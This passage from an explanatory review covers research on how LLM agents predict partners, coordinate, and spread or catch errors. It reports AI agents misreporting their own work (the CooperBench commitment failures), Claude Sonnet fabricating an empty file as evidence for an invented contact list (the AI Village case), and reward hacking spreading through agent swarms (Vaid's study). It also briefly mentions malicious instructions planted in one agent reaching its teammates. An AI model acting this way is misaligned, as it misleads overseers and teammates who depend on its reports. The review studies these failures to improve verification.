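The difference matters because an agent that sees its partner walking can name the current action without anticipating anything. In a further test, Szlatincsán and colleagues gave the two Llama models complete and current knowledge of every object. Adding the partner's state raised the 70B robot's lenient accuracy from 57.0% to 65.6%, but its strict accuracy hardly changed (43.8% and 43.5%). Knowing the partner's state helped the robot recognise what its partner was doing but not foresee what came next. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the robot was wrong about the next type of action more than half the time, since a partner often has several sensible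 options.

Strict scoring may understate how useful a prediction is for dividing the work. If the robot expects the human to fetch a plate and the human opens a cupboard first, the prediction counts as wrong even if the human then fetches the plate. An agent needs to know who will handle the plate to avoid duplicated or forgotten work, and neither score measures whether it predicts that correctly.

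A builder can't judge how accurately an agent predicts its partner by how well it does its own work or how often it mentions that partner. DeepSeek completed the most tasks, but its robot predicted least accurately of the four when nothing was shared. When Szlatincsán and colleagues required predictions, DeepSeek mentioned its partner in nearly every planning step but completed fewer tasks.

### Premature commitment

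Szlatincsán and colleagues think the agents suffer from premature commitment, acting on what they expect the partner to do instead of what they observe. An agent may then treat part of the task as already handled. Suppose the pair has to bring a cup and a plate to the kitchen. The robot expects the human to fetch the plate, so it delivers the cup and declares itself done. The human expects the robot to fetch the plate and stops too, so the plate stays in the dining room even though both agents took only legal actions.

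Unnecessary moving of objects fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, whereas duplicated work should have increased if prediction had made the agents get in each other's way. The drop fits agents that leave too much to each other, much like two order-1 agents that each wait for the other to move. It appeared in all eight comparisons with Gemini and DeepSeek but in only three of eight with the Llama models, so this explanation fits the Llama models less well.

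DeepSeek's results also support the explanation that agents act on their predictions and wrong ones reduce success. As the agents shared more information, the DeepSeek robot's lenient accuracy rose from 27.9% to 49.0%, and the loss of success from predicting shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. Gemini's results follow this pattern only loosely, and those of the Llama models don't follow it at all.

The failed tasks fit the premature-commitment explanation less well. If agents usually forgot only one part of a task, the additional tasks that failed with prediction should have been nearly complete. But in every run, failed tasks were on average 38% to 53% complete, and prediction raised that average in only half of the comparisons. One missing part can be half of a short task, so this doesn't rule out the explanation. A direct test would give some agents correct predictions and others false ones,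 and compare how often each group leaves work undone.

### How far the result extends

Each combination ran only once, so chance alone could explain several of the smaller differences. Chance is less likely to explain their consistency. If prediction had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least 15 of 16 would point the same way only about once in 2,000 tries. The true probability is higher because the comparisons share tasks and models and so are not fully independent.

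None of the four models was among the strongest available in 2026. A more capable model might predict better or recover more easily from a wrong guess. The test with complete object knowledge gives slight support for this. When predicting, the 70B model lost only 1.6 points without the partner's state and 0.6 with it, compared with 6.2 and 2.3 for the 8B model. However, DeepSeek's large losses show that a better planner isn't necessarily less affected.

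A more serious concern is that each agent could generate at most 250 tokens (usually fewer than 200 words) per planning step. An agent that predicted its partner's action had to reason about both agents, write down the prediction and choose its own action within that limit, while an agent that didn't predict could use all the tokens to think about its own action. Planning can suffer badly when a model has less room to reason, as GPT-5.2's did on travel itineraries when its reasoning was switched off. Some of the loss may therefore come from shorter reasoning rather than wrong predictions.

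The prompt was also longer, because it listed the partner's possible actions. A useful comparison would have agents write something equally long but unrelated to the partner.

The simulator carried out every feasible action perfectly and identified objects without error. A real partner sometimes drops a plate or picks up the wrong one, so an agent that assumes its partner has finished a job would be wrong more often than in the simulator.

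These results are good evidence against adding a required prediction to a short planning step, but they are much weaker evidence about a strong model that has thousands of tokens to consider its partner before acting.

### Predicting an unfamiliar partner

In the household tests, each agent worked with a copy of its own model. To test strategies from different sources, Hayler and colleagues asked models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to write programs containing a strategy for each player of a two-player game. The two halves of one program usually worked well together, but scores dropped when the researchers combined halves from different programs, even when the same model had written both.

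The programs often relied on conventions that looked obvious but weren't. In the game where Alice can use a light to tell Bob whether she sees a cat or a dog, some programs listed "cat" and "on" first and paired them. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "off" meant the cat. Alphabetical order can also fail if the partner reads a translation, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

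Models that chose each move as they played also failed with copies of themselves. In that game, GPT-5.2 ended with zero or fewer points 9% of the time, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 53% of the time. In a small version of Hanabi, one common failure was for a player to assume that every card a teammate hinted at was safe to play, while the teammate was following a different convention.

Relying on a prediction can still help when both partners actually share a convention. In another card game, two equally good signalling conventions could each earn the maximum of 10 points, while a safe move guaranteed 8. Nearly all the programs chose the convention that followed alphabetical order, so they scored close to 10 even with unfamiliar partners. Standard methods for training agents to coordinate with strangers don't use the meaning of names, and the resulting agents choose the safe 8.

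### Errors about what the partner knows

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasoning errors behind failed coordination. Two copies of a model receive different professions and the same four words, and win if they choose the same word without communicating. A tailor and a surgeon, for example, get "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what each player knows.

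| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | The word suits both professions |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to choose a tailor's word |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | The word favours neither profession |

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every game under the first two conditions. When one player knew more than the other, most other models made the expected choice in only about 20% to 30% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless it was prompted to consider what its partner knew.

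In failed games where only one player knew the other's profession, the most common errors were about what the partner knew. A model might ignore that the surgeon didn't know about the tailor, or claim that the surgeon did know. When neither player knew, models most often chose the word that suited their own profession, as though it would stand out to everyone. In many failures, though, the model described both players' knowledge correctly in its written reasoning and still chose badly.

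Telling models to reason about their partner reduced lucky matches and sometimes increased expected ones, but coordination improved only for the most capable models. This result fits the idea that the household result could change with stronger models.

The experiment used only ten sets of professions and words. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored best, also generated those sets and classified the reasoning errors, so the results may favour its style of reasoning. The expected answer is debatable when neither player knows the other's profession. A surgeon could infer from "fabric" that the partner works with cloth and choose "stitches". If the partner, a tailor, reasoned the same way, they would win, but Rocca and colleagues would count the match as accidental.

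### Recognising the partner's current job

The cooking agent built by Goel and colleagues keeps a probability for every job its partner could be doing. After a series of moves, the probability of each job is proportional to:

**earlier probability of the job × chance of seeing those moves from a cook doing that job**

Suppose the agent starts by giving a 50% probability to its partner washing and 50% to its partner plating, and the partner then takes two steps towards the sink. If a cook who is washing would take each step with probability 0.8 and one who is plating would do so with probability 0.2, the probability of washing rises to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%. The agent bases the starting probabilities on the jobs the partner seems to have done earlier in the game. It doesn't know how its partner chooses individual moves, so it assumes the partner moves as it would itself.

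In an open kitchen, Goel and colleagues' agent identified its partner's job correctly 79% of the time, and ProAgent did so 78% of the time. But even when it had identified the job correctly, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable job of its own at 41% of decision points, compared with 20% for Goel and colleagues' agent. The newer agent did better because it stopped what it was doing when the partner's moves contradicted its estimate.

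Goel and colleagues tested showing the probabilities to the planner and using them to trigger interruptions, each alone and both together. The table gives average scores.

| Kitchen and partner's preferred jobs | Neither | Shown to planner | Interruptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open; plating and washing | 1,080 | 1,190 | 1,405 | 1,533 |
| Open; chopping and filling pots | 274 | 263 | 305 | 337 |
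| Open; fetching ingredients | 1,015 | 1,110 | 1,325 | 1,420 |
| Ring-shaped; plating and washing | 212 | 566 | 610 | 663 |
| Ring-shaped; chopping and filling pots | 215 | 264 | 225 | 231 |
| Ring-shaped; fetching ingredients | 607 | 439 | 475 | 506 |

Agents that used both outscored those that used neither in five of the six settings, which is the clearest evidence here that tracking a partner can help. Scores varied widely between runs, so the difference in any one setting is uncertain. Specially trained agents still scored higher in most settings.

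This agent estimates what its partner is doing now, which is closer to what lenient scoring measures than to forecasting the next action. The Hanabi agents that gained three points also relied on past behavior, interpreting their partner's last move. Prediction may therefore help most when an agent uses it to explain existing evidence and keeps checking the explanation against new moves.

### Acting on one guess or on probabilities

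None of these experiments tests the same agent with a single guess in one run and probabilities in another. Goel and colleagues' planner received both the probabilities and the most likely job. Their test for interruptions also used both, because it required that the partner's moves contradict the most likely job and that the agent had given that job a high enough probability. Still, a simple calculation shows why probabilities should often be safer than a single guess.

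Return to the plate in the dining room. Let q be the probability that the partner will fetch it, L the loss if nobody does, and W the cost of a wasted trip if both agents go. Leaving the plate has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, while fetching it has an expected loss of qW. The agent should therefore leave the plate only if:

**q > L ÷ (L + W)**

Suppose an agent loses 10 points for a missing plate and 1 for a wasted trip. It should leave the plate to its partner only if the probability that the partner will fetch it is above 91%. If the agent puts that probability at 70% and acts on the most likely outcome, it leaves the plate and loses 3 points on average, whereas an agent that uses the probabilities fetches the plate and loses 0.7. The agent could also wait to see whether its partner heads for the dining room. Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend that deployed systems confirm predictions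 by this kind of observation before acting on them.

If both agents do this calculation, they may both fetch the plate, which is better than neither fetching it. Duplicated work can be more harmful in other tasks. For example, if both agents pay the same bill, they could do more damage than if they left it unpaid for a day.

The probabilities also have to be accurate. If an agent reports 95% when the true chance is 70%, it leaves the plate and again loses 3 points on average. A builder can check accuracy by grouping past predictions by their stated probability. The partner should have taken about nine in ten of the actions that the agent gave a 90% probability. Even accurate probabilities may not show which choice is better. In the matrix game, both choices are equally good if the partner has a 50% chance of taking each action.

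An agent may not need exact numbers to allow for several possibilities. Hayler and colleagues used an automated search to find a short instruction that improves coordination. It tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations their partner might have, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast coordinated better with this instruction than with a handwritten one that banned arbitrary conventions.

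Too much caution can also hurt performance. In a ten-round signalling game similar to the one with the cat and dog, players can learn each other's signals over the rounds. Grok averaged 95.8 points without the handwritten instruction and 50 with it, because it took the safe 5 points in every round. In another game, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. The instruction raised Grok's failure rate from 14% to 30%, as each agent waited for the other to go first. Its average score still improved from about −150 to −16, because waiting loses far fewer points than a collapse.

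## How uncaught errors spread through teams of agents

The agents in kitchens and houses could watch some of what their partners did. In many other teams, agents see less of each other's actions and instead exchange documents, code or answers, so one agent's output becomes part of another's input. A mistake that no verifier catches can spread from agent to agent, which researchers call error propagation.

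Teams can recover from an uncaught error or make it worse, and the outcome seems to depend largely on whether the next agent has its own evidence. An agent that can reread the original question or run the finished program may notice that something is wrong, but one that has only its teammate's output will usually build on the mistake.

### Two coding agents on one program

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source code libraries. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the code. The two features were compatible but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. The agents could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's changes. Software then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

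| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

These percentages come from the published task counts. Khatua and colleagues round the two strongest models' results to 25% for pairs, about half the rate of one agent working alone.

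The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably solve more of these tasks, whether working alone or together. But teams may still do worse than single agents. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, had teams write whole programs from a description, using later models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Their results imply that, averaged over all models and tasks, a team exchanging ordinary messages passed fewer tests than a single agent.

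In CooperBench, agents used as much as a fifth of their steps to message each other, but this did not raise their success rate. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks with or without messages. Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits, but the merging software could resolve most of those conflicts anyway.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each one a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%):** the partner had clearly announced what it was doing, but the agent carried on as if that work did not exist.
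- **Commitment (32%):** the agent did not do what it had promised, and sometimes reported that it had.
- **Communication (26%):** the agents failed to exchange something they needed, for instance because one left a direct question unanswered.

The top two causes differ by only five runs, so their order could be due to chance. Still, the expectation failures are striking because the agent acted on a mistaken belief about its partner's plans even though the partner had announced them. In the matrix game, an agent had to infer its partner's next move.

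Khatua and colleagues traced one failure in which two agents were working on Jinja2, a program that fills in text templates. Its "groupby" function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option, off by default, for treating "CA" and "ca" as different cities. The other had to add an option for reversing the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same few lines of code.

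1. The agents exchanged ten messages, with more than 3,000 words in total, almost all about which lines each would edit.
2. The first agent added its option, switched off by default.
3. The second agent added both options to its own copy so that the two versions would merge without a conflict. It then reported that the first agent's option was on by default.
4. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the pair failed the task.

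All of this was well-formed code. The second agent had a false belief about its partner's work, and the first agent received a message containing that belief and did not correct it.

Checking for merge conflicts would not catch every error of this kind. In another task, one agent rewrote a section of code and told its partner that the two versions should merge cleanly. The merge reported no conflicts, but the partner's new functions were missing from the result.

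On 46 fairly easy tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent had the same independent chance of getting its part right, the two-agent result would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The steeper fall suggests that each extra agent also makes it harder to fit everyone's work together, although 46 tasks is a small sample.

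### Dividing the work in advance

A plan can prevent some of these collisions. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) introduced NP-Bench, a benchmark that compares agents working without coordination, agents warned when a teammate changes something relevant, and agents following a plan made before they start. The plan assigns agents separate files and sets the order in which their changes are merged.

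In the main test, one agent changes an invoice program to store amounts in cents instead of dollars, under a new name. A second agent, working on an older copy, writes code that uses those amounts. The two files merge without a conflict, but the program is broken unless the second agent adapts to the change.

Claude Opus 4.8 produced a working program in all 15 runs with a plan. It failed in all 15 runs without coordination and in all 15 where it received a warning instead of a plan. With a plan, GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five runs and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five. Neither succeeded without a plan.

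This comparison favours the plan because the plan gave the second agent the exact new format, while the warning indicated only that something might be changing. An agent cannot use a format it hasn't been given, so the result mainly shows the value of having that information. Muku acknowledges that the test does not separate the effect of sending a message early from the effect of making it specific. Muku also specified by hand which files each task would affect, and a builder would have to work this out for every new project.

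In five runs of another test, no agent edited a file that the plan had assigned to a teammate, though it was less obvious beforehand that agents would stick to the plan.

In Muku's scripted simulations, a warning worked when one agent finished before the next began. When agents worked at the same time, the warning arrived after they had made the conflicting edits. ProAgent's Belief Correction similarly comes too late to stop a bad move.

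### The size of an error along a chain

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an error each agent passes on. They had a team of agents answer a question, then repeated the run with an error inserted. A language model compared the two runs and scored, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output had changed.

Suppose a researcher passes notes to an analyst, who passes conclusions to a writer. Four quantities describe what happens to an inserted error:

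- z is the size of the error.
- b is the share of it that enters an agent's input directly.
- a is the share of the previous agent's changed output that enters the next agent's input.
- m is the share of the change in an agent's input that survives in its output.

If the error enters only at the researcher, the change in the writer's output is:

**y = m<sub>3</sub> · a<sub>3</sub> · m<sub>2</sub> · a<sub>2</sub> · m<sub>1</sub> · b<sub>1</sub> · z**

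For example, if every m is 0.6, every a is 0.8 and every b is 1, inserting an error of size 0.5 changes the researcher's output by 0.30, the analyst's by 0.14 and the writer's by 0.07. The error shrinks at each hand-off because a × m is less than 1, and it would grow if a × m were greater than 1.

Now suppose the error is in a document that all three agents read. Each agent receives it directly, along with whatever the previous agent passed on. With the same numbers, the writer's output changes by 0.51, more than seven times as much.

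| Where the error enters | Researcher's output | Analyst's output | Writer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the researcher only | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| In a document all three read | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

Yu and colleagues track four kinds of error, including factual mistakes and irrelevant content. Their full model therefore replaces a, b and m with matrices, so one kind of error can turn into another. When a team branches, the model adds up the contributions from every path.

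Their experiments show the same contrast. They tested three Qwen models in six team structures on questions that require facts from several documents. An error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error inserted at one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. With the 14-billion-parameter model, an error in the shared input cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh of interconnected agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a team with a feedback loop.

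Yu and colleagues also used measurements of individual agents to predict which arrangements would be most vulnerable. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the intermediate steps. On ErrPropBench-10, a set of 1,500 questions in ten settings, with subjects ranging from photosynthesis to blockchain, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Predictions of the size of the change were less dependable, with average errors between 0.02 and 0.49. A builder could use the method to compare team designs, but should be cautious about using it to forecast the damage from a particular error.

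The formula can also help to find a faulty agent. An agent with visibly bad output may only be passing on another agent's mistake. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most identified the disabled one 43% of the time. Subtracting the change that each agent had inherited from earlier ones raised this to 77%.

### Chains that correct mistakes

Agents later in a chain sometimes correct errors in the answers they receive. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers on ten subjects along chains of two or three models. Each model received the original question and all earlier answers before writing its own. They scored each answer for unsupported claims on a scale from 0 to 1. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last.

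Jamshidi and colleagues also traced individual claims from one answer to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged, and made 7.3% worse. Most of the remaining claims disappeared, and in a few cases an agent spoiled or removed a true claim. This may be why factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%, even as unsupported claims became less common.

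Seeing earlier answers seems to help, but some of the fall to 0.27 probably comes from ending the chain with a different model. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer in these chains and that LLaMA-3-70B always wrote the last answer in chains of three. In other tests, which varied the order, GPT-5.3's answers scored about 0.33 when it came last in a chain of three, compared with 0.42 when it came first.

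These agents were well placed to correct mistakes because each had the question and could draw on its own knowledge of the subject. An agent that receives a plan to carry out has less reason to doubt it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Barrak of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

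### When an error becomes evidence

An error is harder to remove once it has left a trace that looks like independent evidence. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of these agents were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a name that suggested an export of the list, instead of replying that no such list existed.

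Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Each agent lost more than eight hours of work.

Creating an empty file is a legal action, and the file would have passed a format check. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. Agents could then have seen that Sonnet had created the file in its own attempt to answer the request, and that nobody had found the original list.

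### Coordinators and the spread of cheating

A central coordinator gives a team one place to stop an error before it reaches the final result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) found that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents, compared with 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. The independent agents did not exchange messages, so mistakes did not spread between them, but no other agent questioned those mistakes before they went into the combined answer.

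Errors grew even with a coordinator. A coordinator can also introduce errors, and if it sends the same faulty instruction to every agent, the effect is like that of an error in a document they all share. Coordinators can also cause delays, which is why Cursor removed the agent that reviewed and combined its workers' code.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied agents that get credit for a task by cheating instead of doing the work. The experiments used about 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. Some agents seldom cheated on their own, but 94% of them did once they had watched a teammate get away with it. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents next to a cheater and 2% for the others.

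Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop other agents from copying it. A verifier can keep dishonest work out of the finished product, but the attempt may already have influenced every agent that saw it. Hiding rejected attempts from the rest of the team might help, but it would also prevent agents from learning from their teammates' honest mistakes.

### Verification at hand-offs

Checking work as it passes between agents can stop an error before another agent builds on it. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), the planner, GPT-4.1, divides a task into parts, names the output of each part and writes tests for it. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a model judge. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then does the work and tries again if an output fails any test. After repeated failures, GPT-4.1 writes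 a new plan.

The table shows the percentage of tasks this system answered correctly, compared with GPT-4.1 working alone, a team without a verifier, and a team with a general-purpose model judge.

| Task | GPT-4.1 alone | Team, no verifier | Team, general judge | Team, planner's checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several news articles | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| Short programs | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
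| Harder programs | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| School mathematics | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

Without a verifier, the team did worse than GPT-4.1 alone on all five kinds of task. With the planner's checks, it did better than GPT-4.1 alone on all five, but only by 0.4 points on olympiad problems. These models are old, and the small one made many mistakes for a verifier to catch, so a team of current models would probably gain less.

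A check may need information from earlier in the plan. The task in one problem was to determine whether some value of x fails to solve the equation (1 + a)x<sup>4</sup> + x<sup>3</sup> − (3a + 2)x<sup>2</sup> − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. An agent rearranged the equation to give a as a fraction, noticed that the denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and proposed both. But x = −2 also makes the numerator zero, so it solves the equation for every a. The general judge received only the last step and accepted the answer. The planner's check also included the result of an earlier step, so it caught the mistake.

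Many errors still got through. On the harder programs, the team gave a wrong final answer on 71.6% of tasks, and the general judge accepted all of these answers. The planner's checks reduced false acceptances to 23.0% of tasks, but they also rejected a correct answer on 21.6%. On olympiad mathematics, the planner's checks accepted a wrong answer on 55.4% of tasks.

Badly written checks can be worse than none. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the planner, the team answered 74.2% of the news questions correctly without a verifier and 79.0% with the general judge, but only 64.6% with the planner's own checks. Most checks for these questions were instructions to a model judge, because few of the answers could be tested with code.

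Xue and colleagues designed hand-off checks for agents that depend on each other's unfinished work. Each agent records the interface of its part of the program, including the names of its functions, their inputs and what they return. Its partners write their own parts to match. When the agent submits its code, a program compares the code with the recorded interface and rejects any mismatch it can prove. If the recorded interface changes, the agents that rely on it cannot finish until they have read the new version.

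This lets a program check part of what an agent would otherwise have to predict about its partner. An agent no longer has to guess whether its partner will keep a function's name, because the system rejects the partner's code if the name has changed without a new agreement. But the program checks the code without running it, so it can confirm that a function returns a number but not that the number is right.

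This system's test pass rate was 28.2% higher than that of a team that exchanged ordinary messages, and it finished in 16.5% less time. It also did 10.6% better than a single agent. Xue and colleagues also had the system deliver useful findings to agents when they open the relevant code, so the checks account for only part of the gain. Malicious instructions planted in one agent reached its teammates 95% of the time when agents exchanged ordinary messages, but never when agents were restricted to structured records.

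### Verifiers that share a blind spot

A model judge may miss an error because it would have made the same one. Suppose a judge checks an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. It accepts a wrong answer only if its own answer is wrong in the same way:

**chance of accepting an error = chance that the judge is also wrong × chance that the two wrong answers match**

Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a judge is wrong on 10% of the problems the first agent gets wrong, it reaches the same wrong answer, and so accepts the error, on about 6% of them. A judge that is a copy of the first agent's model is likely to get many of the same problems wrong. If it is wrong on 70% of them, it accepts about 42% of the errors, and probably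 more, since two copies should agree on a wrong answer more often than two different models.

The two agents may also have learned the same outdated fact or read an ambiguous request the same way. Asking the judge again would not help much in these cases, just as repeated predictions don't help an agent that misunderstands its partner.

Reid and colleagues advise builders to find out which agents share a model and to use different models where possible, especially for judging. Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The 60% figure comes from comparing different models, and the agents that searched for the imaginary contact list came from more than one company. A judge that shares the planner's model can still be worthwhile if it has a different task, such as BlackSwan's search for specific faults.

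Tests that run the team's combined work are less prone to this problem because their results do not depend on a model's judgment. They can still have gaps if a model wrote them, since it may leave out the case it misunderstood. In CooperBench, people wrote the tests without help from coding assistants and kept them hidden from the agents.
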